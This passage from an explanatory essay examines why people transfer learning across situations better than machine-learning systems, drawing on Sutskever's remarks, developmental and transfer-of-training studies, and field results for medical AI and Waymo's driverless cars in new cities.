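For example, a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each manoeuvre. Sutskever also imagines two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agree that the second will probably have the better career. Sutskever argues that models are like the first student because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He also describes a coding assistant that introduces a second bug when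 it fixes the first, then brings back the first when it fixes the second.

He considers evolution as a possible reason, since it may have helped people a great deal with vision, hearing and movement. He believes that at the age of five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, even though small children spend most of their time at home and see little variety. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and our ancestors did neither. He concludes that people may just have "better machine learning, period", meaning a better general method of learning. He says he has ideas about this method but cannot discuss them.

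This argument is weaker than it looks, because mathematics and programming, though recent, may draw on much older abilities, such as language and keeping track of objects. Students also come to them after many years of other learning.

Sutskever was more specific about one possible ingredient, a *value function*, which estimates how much reward a learner can still expect from its present situation. Write V(s) for the estimate in situation s. If an action brings an immediate reward r and leads to situation s′, the learner can judge the action at once by

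δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a completed drive is worth 1 point and a learner driver thinks she has a 90% chance of completing it. She takes a bend too fast, and her estimate falls to 60%. δ is then −0.3, so she knows she made a mistake without crashing. Sutskever suspects that emotions serve as a value function in people. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles but took hours to choose his socks. But he concedes that an agent can learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly. A value function might therefore explain why ten hours of practice are enough, but it doesn't explain why a skill learned in one setting works in another.

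His remarks and the research on human learning suggest five main explanations for the human advantage:

- People already know a great deal about how the world works.
- They get a different amount or kind of experience, in a different order.
- They experiment, and so learn what causes what.
- They go on learning while they use what they have learned.
- They have lived in many domains, while a specialised system has trained in one, so the comparison is uneven.

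### Taking away prior knowledge

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on prior knowledge by making that knowledge useless in a game. The player has to fetch a key and take it to a door, while climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The researchers made versions of the game that looked different but had the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version once, without being told the goal.

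| Change to the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects look like something else, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
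| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Decoy blocks hide the position of the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All visual knowledge about objects is useless | 20 | 40 | About 9 times the original |

Players used their knowledge to guess the goal. In the original game, nearly all fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. Very general knowledge mattered most. Not knowing which things were objects slowed players down more than not knowing what the objects were.

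When all the visual cues were removed, people took eleven times as long and moved almost randomly. This probably understates the effect, because many players gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep the others playing.

The changed games might simply have been harder to see, so Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on versions of a smaller game. The agent had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders, so disguising them should not have affected its performance, and in three of the four altered versions it didn't. In the fourth, where things of the same kind no longer looked alike, the agent needed nearly twice as many steps. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which responds in the same way to the same pattern anywhere on the screen and so, in effect, has one piece of prior knowledge built in.

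In the original form of the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the agent about 4 million, 1,300 times as many. When the researchers disguised the objects and platforms, people needed 6,500, and the agent still needed 600 times as many. This removed only a small part of the human advantage, but players could still rely on other knowledge, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. The researchers could not test the agent on the version that took people 20 minutes, because that game was too large for it. Prior knowledge clearly explains much of people's speed, but the experiment does not show whether it explains all of their advantage over the agent.

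Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another game, a robot and a princess stood on a screen with rewards hidden in the empty space. The 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. This fits the theory of domain generalisation, since an assumption that helps in some domains will be false in others.

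The experiment does not show whether people are born with this knowledge or learn it. By the age of two months, infants seem to expect an object to move as a connected whole. They begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and they recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues point out that the knowledge that appears earliest in infants also mattered most in their game. With so few kinds of knowledge to compare, this could be a coincidence. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) also attribute people's ability to learn from few examples to common-sense knowledge about objects and other people, which they write comes "through evolution, experience, or both".

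### How much children need to see

If people recognise distorted pictures because they have seen so many pictures, young children should be much worse than adults at recognising them. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) tested this with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Most of them saw photographs with random black and white pixels or with a distortion that smears the outlines. Each photograph appeared for 0.3 seconds, and the child pointed to one of 16 categories.

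Children aged four to six recognised fewer photographs than adults, even without distortion, but distortion reduced their accuracy by nearly the same proportion. Much of the remaining difference came from a few categories. The youngest children recognised 36% of the undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but did almost as well as adults on cars and aeroplanes. Children also tended to fail on the same distorted photographs as adults. Error consistency, κ, averaged 0.36 between people of different age groups and 0.13 between people and models.

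Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images a child has seen, which depends on what counts as an image. If a five-year-old has been awake for an average of 12 hours a day, that adds up to about 79 million seconds. At one image per minute, the child has seen 1.3 million images, about as many as ImageNet contains. If every fixation counts as an image, the total is about 200 million, because young children move their eyes to a new point about 2.6 times per second.

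Even on the highest estimates of how much people see, the models needed more images to become as robust. By the ages of 13 to 15, people have made about 779 million fixations. A model called SWAG was about as robust as this age group, but it had processed 7.2 billion images, counting repeats. Two models trained on ImageNet had processed about as many images as the youngest children had made fixations, and were 15% to 30% less robust than those children. The result is less clear if repeats don't count. Under one of the counting rules, a model trained on 14 million different images used data about as efficiently as a six- or seven-year-old.

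The comparison with models somewhat favours people, because the researchers used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. They also tested no children under four, and children already had most of the robustness by that age. Still, the results make it unlikely that people are robust just because they have seen more than the models have.

The researchers suggest three other explanations. Children may get better data, since they watch things move and can also touch and hear them. They may start with useful assumptions, for instance about physics. They may also create extra training data by recombining memories in imagination and dreams. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

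### What a network learns from a child's view

Researchers can test whether a child's visual experience is special by training a network on it. The main source of such data is SAYCam, a set of recordings from head-mounted cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week, from about six months to two and a half years of age. The recordings total roughly 500 hours, according to an early experiment, *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020).

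Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained a separate network on each child's recordings. Without labels or built-in knowledge of objects or people, the networks learned to produce similar features for different views of the same image. Orhan and Lake then tested these features on nine tasks, such as naming objects and places, training at most one further layer for each task.

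The networks reached between 64.5% and 69.7% of the score of a network trained the same way on all of ImageNet, compared with 18.6% for an untrained network. The best result came from 194 hours of one child's recordings, or about 16 days of waking life, and equalled that of a network trained on a tenth of ImageNet. A general learning method can therefore learn a lot from a child's experience without strong innate knowledge. However, these percentages compare the networks with another network, not with children, and Orhan and Lake cite research in which four- and five-year-olds outperform capable vision models on hard recognition tasks. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) still calls the need for strong innate biases one of the most significant open questions in developmental psychology.

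The children's recordings do not seem to be better training data than the same amount of other video. A network trained on 200 hours of recordings from adults' head cameras scored 65.6%, about the same as the networks trained on the children's recordings. One trained on 200 hours of short YouTube clips, which are far more varied, did slightly better, at 74.5%.

The children's networks also relied more on the background than the ImageNet network did. A child sees the same cup in the same kitchen hundreds of times, so the kitchen becomes a cue for the cup, as grass does for the cow. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network may need images of objects against many backgrounds before it learns to ignore the background. Children manage with the few backgrounds at home, so something besides what they see must help them. For example,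 they can pick up the cup and carry it into another room, while the network only receives images.

A child also hears people talk about what it sees. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) builds on a 2024 experiment in which Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of one child's video and the accompanying speech. The method resembles CLIP's, with video frames as the images and the words spoken at the time as the captions. In the test, the network had to choose which of four pictures matched a word. It did well on 22 categories with pictures from the child's recordings, but only modestly on 64 categories with pictures from other sources.

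The 2026 study used automatic transcription to extend this to all three children, with about 266,000 utterances. Networks trained on one child's data could match words to pictures from another child's home. They also transferred to some degree to photographs of objects on plain white backgrounds. Differences between the children's data mattered more than the design of the network.

CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images. These networks learned from a tiny fraction of that amount, so learning the meanings of common words does not require data on that scale. But their modest results on unfamiliar pictures provide no evidence that training a network on what a child sees enables it to transfer what it learns as well as a child does.

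### Seeing poorly at first

The order of experience may matter as well as the amount. Newborns see a blurred, faint and almost colourless world, and their vision takes years to mature, while networks usually train on sharp, colourful images from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and degraded a network's training images to match. As training went on, the images became sharper and more colourful, and faint detail became more visible.

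The last of these changes, the development of contrast sensitivity, turned out to matter most. Any image can be broken down into patterns of light and dark, from coarse to fine. The researchers removed every pattern weaker than a threshold

T = P β (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

where P is the strength of the image's strongest pattern, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1 at a simulated age of t months, and β and λ are constants. Suppose λ is 100 and C reaches 0.8 at 200 months. The threshold is then a tenth of its value at birth, so the network receives much fainter patterns than before. Strong, coarse patterns mostly carry an object's overall shape, and weak ones carry more of its texture.

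The researchers tested the network on images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. When adults choose either the shape or the texture, they choose the shape about 96% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way on 1.5 million images did so 34% of the time. Three versions of the developmental training raised this to 70%, 83% and 90%. The mildest version also raised ordinary accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%, while the version that reached 83% lowered it by 4.3 points. In a similar comparison, developing contrast sensitivity alone gave 73% shape choices, compared with 41% for developing sharpness alone.

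Networks trained this way were also about twice as accurate as ordinary networks on images with strong noise, blur or bad weather. The result for noise is better evidence of transfer than the result for blur, because the training data included blurred images but none with added noise.

When Lu and colleagues trained the network on the same degraded images in random order, it relied less on shape. This suggests that preferences formed early in training persist, but a stronger preference for shape does not guarantee better transfer. Some of the networks they tested strongly preferred shape but were still poor at finding shapes hidden in natural scenes.

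Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results without labels in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*. Over the first 30% of training, their images went from grey to coloured and from blurred to sharp. Throughout training, the network also learned to give neighbouring video frames similar features, because such frames usually show the same object. This method outperformed ordinary training on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images, whether the training videos showed single objects or came from one child's SAYCam recordings. The gain does not come from the order of the images alone, because ordinary training made no use of neighbouring frames.

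Children born with cataracts that are later removed can have lasting difficulty with the arrangement of parts in an image. Lu and colleagues think this is probably because the children missed part of the slow development of vision. But they also spent months or years with hardly any useful vision, which could explain the difficulty just as well.

### Children as experimenters

The head-camera networks learn only from recorded video, while a child can also act, which can settle questions that watching leaves open. In *Serious Fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) gave preschool children a box with two levers. Some children saw both levers go down at the same moment and two toys pop up, so they could not tell which lever worked which toy. These children tended to keep playing with the box, even though they could have had a new one. Children who had seen the levers work separately preferred the new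 box.

Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011), in *Where Science Starts*, gave children two joined beads. Children often pulled the pair apart and tried each bead separately if they had learned that only certain beads make a machine light up, but rarely did so if they had learned that every bead does.

Children can also be less set in their assumptions than adults. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014), in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, used a machine that lit up only when certain objects were on it together. Preschoolers worked this out more readily than adults, who tended to assume that a single object was enough. Prior knowledge hindered the adults, as it did the players who ran straight to the princess.

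Such experiments could help with transfer. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent robust to enough shifts must have learned an approximate causal model, and experiments are the most direct way to learn one. Ilievski and colleagues contrast people, who reason about causes, with statistical learning systems, which mostly rely on correlations. They consider finding the relevant causes in raw data such as pixels to be a major unsolved problem.

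But these studies did not test whether children who experiment transfer better than children who only watch the same events. Acting is also not enough by itself. The agent in the video game study learned far more slowly than people, even though it pressed keys 4 million times and its algorithm rewarded curiosity. Children may choose more informative actions, or they may interpret the results better, in which case the explanation is again prior knowledge.

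### Learning during use

A new employee keeps learning on the job, but a language model usually doesn't, at least not in the same way, because its weights stay fixed after training. It can use information from its current conversation or notes, but it doesn't retain the rest. Sutskever argues that people have far less knowledge than models contain and rely on *continual learning* instead. He imagines a future system as an eager 15-year-old who knows little but can go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

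Memory matters for some tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored several times higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. But its weights did not change, so that result shows the value of remembering within a task, not of continual learning in Sutskever's sense.

Changing the weights risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites old skills. Ilievski and colleagues describe systems that instead store individual examples and compare each new case with them. Such a system can add examples without losing the old ones, but it works only if its representations make the right examples look similar. Ordinary networks can also avoid forgetting. Xi and colleagues trained agents in two environments, one after the other, and the agents rarely lost much of the first skill.

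Continual learning explains some human abilities better than others. It could explain why a person gets better at a new job over six months while a model repeats the same mistakes. It explains little about the children in the study by Huber and colleagues, who saw each distorted photograph for a third of a second and whose only feedback was a score after every 20 photographs. A direct test, which Sutskever's argument lacks, would give the same model a series of new tasks, once with fixed weights and once with weights that change as it works.

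### How far people transfer

A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours has spent some 16 years learning to see, move, judge distances and predict what other people will do, and has probably ridden in cars and on a bicycle. A specialised system may have trained on only one kind of data, such as photographs from a few wildlife cameras. Ilievski and colleagues similarly point out that people draw on a lifetime of experience when they learn from a few examples. Part of the human advantage over specialised systems may therefore come from training on many domains.

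This also suggests a way to test whether people have a better general method of learning. If they do, we might expect long practice in one narrow field to help them in others. Psychologists have looked for such effects for more than a century and have found few.

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had people practise estimating the areas of small rectangles until they were much better at it. With other shapes and larger sizes, they improved only about a third to a half as much. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice helps with a new task only to the extent that the two tasks share elements.

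Later results seemed to conflict, and *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) argued that researchers were using "far transfer" for different things. It proposed describing each case by what the person has to transfer and how the context changes. The context can differ in subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and form, such as a written test or a practical task. Suppose a student learns in a physics lesson to change one thing at a time, and a year later uses this at home to find out why her bread won't rise. The subject, place, time and purpose have all changed, whereas only the place changes when a robot tidies a new kitchen.

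Sala and Gobet combined the results of many training studies in *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016), *When the Music's Over* (2017) and *Working Memory Training in Typically Developing Children* (2017). They measured each effect as

g = (average score with training − average score without) / standard deviation

The last column of the table expresses this as the percentage of untrained children the average trained child would outscore, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If training had no effect, the percentage would be 50%.

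| Training | Skills tested | Effect size | Untrained children outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Mathematics, reading and general thinking | 0.34 | 63% |
| Music | Academic and general thinking skills | 0.16 | 56% |
| Working memory | Similar memory tasks (near transfer) | 0.46 | 68% |
| Working memory | Other skills (far transfer) | 0.12 | 55% |

The respectable figure for chess may partly reflect extra attention or higher expectations, because few of the studies gave the other children an equally engaging activity. Better-designed music studies found smaller effects. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined meta-analyses of several kinds of training. After they corrected for placebo effects and for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, the average far transfer was zero.

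This resembles the results for agents trained in one environment, which also improved a great deal there and very little elsewhere. It also casts doubt on Sutskever's example of the two student programmers. The first student's 10,000 hours of narrow practice transfer poorly. The second student probably does well at work because of whatever made 100 hours of practice enough. Sutskever says that this student has "it", a quality that was there before the practice.

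Bransford and Schwartz (1999) objected in *Rethinking Transfer* that most experiments ask people to solve new problems alone, with no chance to learn. Earlier experience may help people learn a new subject faster, which these experiments don't measure. The image models of Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed this benefit, since those trained on more photographs needed fewer drawings to learn to recognise drawings.

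Another reply is that chess lessons are too narrow and too short. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, estimated that each additional year of schooling raises IQ by about one to five points. School covers many subjects over many years, so the result is compatible with the idea that broad training transfers better than narrow training. But the study did not vary the number of subjects, and students who stay in school longer also get more practice at taking tests.

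The low figures are also compatible with people coping well with new situations. A child who takes up chess already has years of experience in many domains, and the studies measure only what the lessons add. They are evidence against broad transfer from narrow practice, but people could still transfer well because their experience as a whole is broad.

### Which explanations have experimental support

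Prior knowledge has the best experimental support, because people became up to eleven times slower when Dubey and colleagues prevented them from using it. How much of that knowledge is innate remains unknown. The order of visual experience also has experimental support, but mainly from work on object recognition in neural networks. The amount of visual experience is an unlikely explanation, given how robust four-year-olds already are.

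The experiments that children carry out are well documented, but their contribution to transfer is still a conjecture. The suggested roles of continual learning, emotions and dreams are also conjectures. It is plausible that people benefit from having lived in many domains, and this fits the research on transfer, but researchers can't test it by raising children in a single domain.

Sutskever's explanation, that people have a better method of learning, is the hardest to test because people and models never start with the same knowledge. The head-camera studies come closest to giving them the same experience, and so far the networks in these studies have not matched children. That could mean children learn by a better method, but they could also touch things, move around and ask questions, and their brains benefited from evolution.

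## How deployed systems perform in new places

When a system moves to a new hospital or city, the equipment, the people and the way staff work all change at once, and often the software does too. Field results therefore show how much accuracy a system loses in a real move, but they seldom show which change caused the loss. They may also understate the loss, because companies and hospitals have little reason to publish failures.

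Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers usually report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one pneumonia detector on the NIH X-rays, one on the Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both, but none on the Indiana X-rays. The table gives each detector's AUC on new patients.

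| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on pooled data from those hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. This drop exaggerates the loss in performance, because 0.931 overstated how well the network detected pneumonia. Its AUC was only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from NIH. About nine in ten X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the others came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, would therefore give an AUC of 0.861.

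The network could easily learn such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

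To test whether this caused the poor transfer, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The sets had the same overall rate of pneumonia and differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
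| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did as well in Indiana as at its training sites. As the rates became more unequal, it did better at its training sites and worse in Indiana. The researchers changed only the rates, so this is unusually good evidence that unequal rates caused the gap in performance.

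The hospital was a spurious feature, like the grass in the cow example, but here pooling the data created the problem. Recognising the hospital doesn't help a network that trains at only one. Adding a second domain can provide examples that contradict a misleading cue, as farm B did, but it can also introduce a new one if the answer is more common in one domain than in the other. Training at a single hospital doesn't reliably avoid this problem either. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department.

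Even so, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score of the three in Indiana. Pooling may have helped despite the shortcut, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the score could plausibly lie between 0.745 and 0.885. The hospitals also differed in ways the researchers could not control. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

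Pathology models pretrained on far more data still encode which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large models that turn images of tissue into embeddings. In nine of them, an image's 200 nearest neighbours were more likely to share its medical centre than its type of cancer. The exception, Virchow2, was more robust than its predecessor, so developers may be making progress. A classifier trained on these embeddings could learn to use the hospital information as a shortcut for diagnosis, though it won't necessarily do so.

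### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can kill within days, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the American software company Epic Systems released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis at short intervals, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

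Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In Michigan, Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

The fall to 0.63 combines a change of hospital with a stricter test. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after clinicians had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definition. Only running the Michigan test at Epic's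 original hospitals could separate the two effects.

The first version's results varied widely at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The first version used the same coefficients everywhere, while the second trains on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. To compare the health systems, they set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

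| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results roughly matched the company's figures. The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse at every site. But every site had supplied its own labelled history before the model went live, so this is not domain generalisation. The researchers could not say how the model would have done without that step. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the local data from that of the new algorithm and definition.

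The sites also still differed after local training. A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan and nowhere else. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that develop during a long stay, which are harder to predict. The model did worst in Michigan and Oregon, which are specialist centres with more complex patients. Some of the variation probably reflects harder cases rather than poorer transfer, as with the dense wheat fields in WILDS.

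These results come from live use, so the model's alerts may have affected them. A patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt them to order both, which would make the prediction count as correct. The effect was probably small, because the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

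### Medical systems that kept their accuracy

A model can transfer well after training at a single hospital. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built Sepsis Watch from its own records of 2014 and 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues applied it to 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio in 2020 and 2021, and its AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025). The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives the original AUC as 0.882 in one passage and 0.83 in another, both lower than the AUCs in Ohio.

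A high AUC did not make the model equally useful everywhere. The department with the highest AUC was a small one with no hospital attached. If staff require one alert in five to be right, the model would catch 27% of sepsis cases there, compared with 76% at the largest department, probably because sepsis is rarer at the small one. When sepsis is rarer, a smaller share of alerts can be right even if the AUC is the same. Suppose a model flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 5% of the rest. If 40 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, it raises 24 correct alerts and 48 false ones, so a third are right. If only 10 have sepsis, it raises 6 correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so roughly one in nine is right.

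Duke's own staff did much of this work, and they used old records, so no clinician in Ohio acted on an alert. The test also covered only the first 36 hours after patients arrived in an emergency department, which may be the easier part of the problem if Epic's results are a guide.

The closest medical counterpart to a domain generalisation benchmark is *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer* (Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues, 2025), a study of ovarian tumours. The researchers collected 17,119 ultrasound images from 20 centres in eight countries, taken with 21 ultrasound systems. For each of 19 centres, they trained a network on images from the other centres and tested it on images from that one. They also gave the test cases to 33 expert and 33 less experienced examiners.

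| | F1 score (%) | Cancers found (%) | Benign tumours recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks at unseen centres | 83.5 | 84.9 | 87.3 |
| Expert examiners | 79.5 | 82.4 | 82.7 |
| Less experienced examiners | 74.1 | 78.7 | 77.3 |

The networks had a higher F1 score than each of the 66 examiners on the cases that examiner had judged. The F1 score balances missed cancers against false alarms. The networks also beat the experts' average at every centre except Monza and Cagliari in Italy.

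This is strong evidence that a specialised system can match people at new sites when it trains on many similar ones. It does not show how many centres are needed for this, because every network trained on nearly all of them. The comparison is also limited because the examiners judged stored images, whereas in a clinic they would move the probe themselves. All the test patients had surgery, so the test left out patients whose doctors had judged a cyst harmless enough to watch.

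Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease has performed well in actual use. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) sampled 4,537 of the roughly 600,000 patients it had screened, at 45 sites. The system detected 97.0% of cases of severe disease and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients. For sight-threatening disease, a broader category, the figures were 95.9% and 94.9%, compared with 91.4% and 95.4% in an earlier trial in Thailand.

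Google had trained the system partly on images from Indian hospitals, so India was not strictly a new domain. The percentages also leave out photographs that the system rejected as too poor to judge. It rejected 21% of them, while human graders rejected 13%, and it rejected about a third of those from patients over 60. The clinics referred these patients to a specialist, which kept the system safe but led to unnecessary appointments. A system that can reject difficult cases may stay accurate in a new place by rejecting more of them.

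Other companies' products have done less well in India. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several and found that they detected between 59.7% and 97.7% of cases and cleared between 14.3% and 96.0% of healthy patients. Brant and colleagues, most of whom worked for Google or its sister company Verily, believed theirs was the first large report on an approved eye-disease system after its release, which would mean that nobody had published a comparable check on the other products.

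Results in radiology are similarly mixed. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that most AUCs at new sites were 0.90 or higher. The losses tended to be more false alarms and probabilities that no longer matched the real frequency of disease. None of the studies it covered had followed a system in live use. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, a later test in two countries, reports strong results for collapsed lungs and fractures and weaker ones for subtler conditions, with differences between centres. That test used the manufacturer's default thresholds, as a hospital might if it installed the system without adjusting it.

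### Driverless cars in new cities

The evidence on driving comes mostly from what companies do when they expand, because driving has no equivalent of a fixed set of patients on which to compare an old site with a new one. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. In November 2025, Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced that its cars would begin driving with nobody at the wheel in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, before opening to the public. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Opens Up Service in Orlando, Dallas, Houston, & San Antonio* (2026) reported that the cars were carrying passengers in the last four cities by late February 2026.

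People in the industry have long contrasted Waymo, which maps each city and adapts to it, with Tesla, which aims for a car that can drive anywhere. Waymo now describes its system as generalisable too, and claims that it copes with bright sun, sudden downpours and freezing temperatures. InsideEVs quotes the company as saying that operating in more than five cities, and testing in others, had made the system adaptable enough to expand.

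Waymo's procedure suggests that a new city still takes some preparation. When Waymo (2026) announced its arrival in Sacramento in February, it began with people driving the cars by hand so that the system could "get to know" the city's streets. Waymo attributes its success to an "operational playbook" as well as to the software. A smooth launch is therefore evidence about the whole operation, including local driving and the choice of where and when to run. It does not show how the software would perform in a city where it had never been driven.

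Waymo also chooses which city to enter next and can wait until it feels ready, so its cities are not a random sample of all cities. In July 2026, Quartz (2026) listed eleven places where the public could hail a Waymo, including San Francisco, Phoenix, Atlanta and Miami. None has winters as snowy as those of Denver, which was among the next four. For Denver, Waymo planned to use vehicles with its sixth-generation system, which it had designed with snow in mind. Success in the first eleven places is therefore weaker evidence about the next one than it would be if they had been drawn at random, as the theory of Blanchard and colleagues assumes.

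Safety totals are also weak evidence of how a system performs somewhere new. CleanTechnica reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, but most of those miles come from the places where the company has operated longest. Serious crashes are too rare to show quickly whether the cars are less safe in a new city. Suppose the system averages one serious crash every 5 million miles in its established cities. If it were equally safe in a new city, it would have an 82% chance of having no serious crashes in its first million miles there. If it were twice as dangerous, the chance would still be 67%, so a clean record over that distance would hardly distinguish the two.

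The 200 million miles, or 8 million hours at an average of 25 miles per hour, can't be compared directly with the ten hours in which a teenager learns to drive. The cars covered that distance in use, much of it after they could already drive well, so it doesn't measure how much practice they needed. The ten hours also leave out everything the teenager had learned before.

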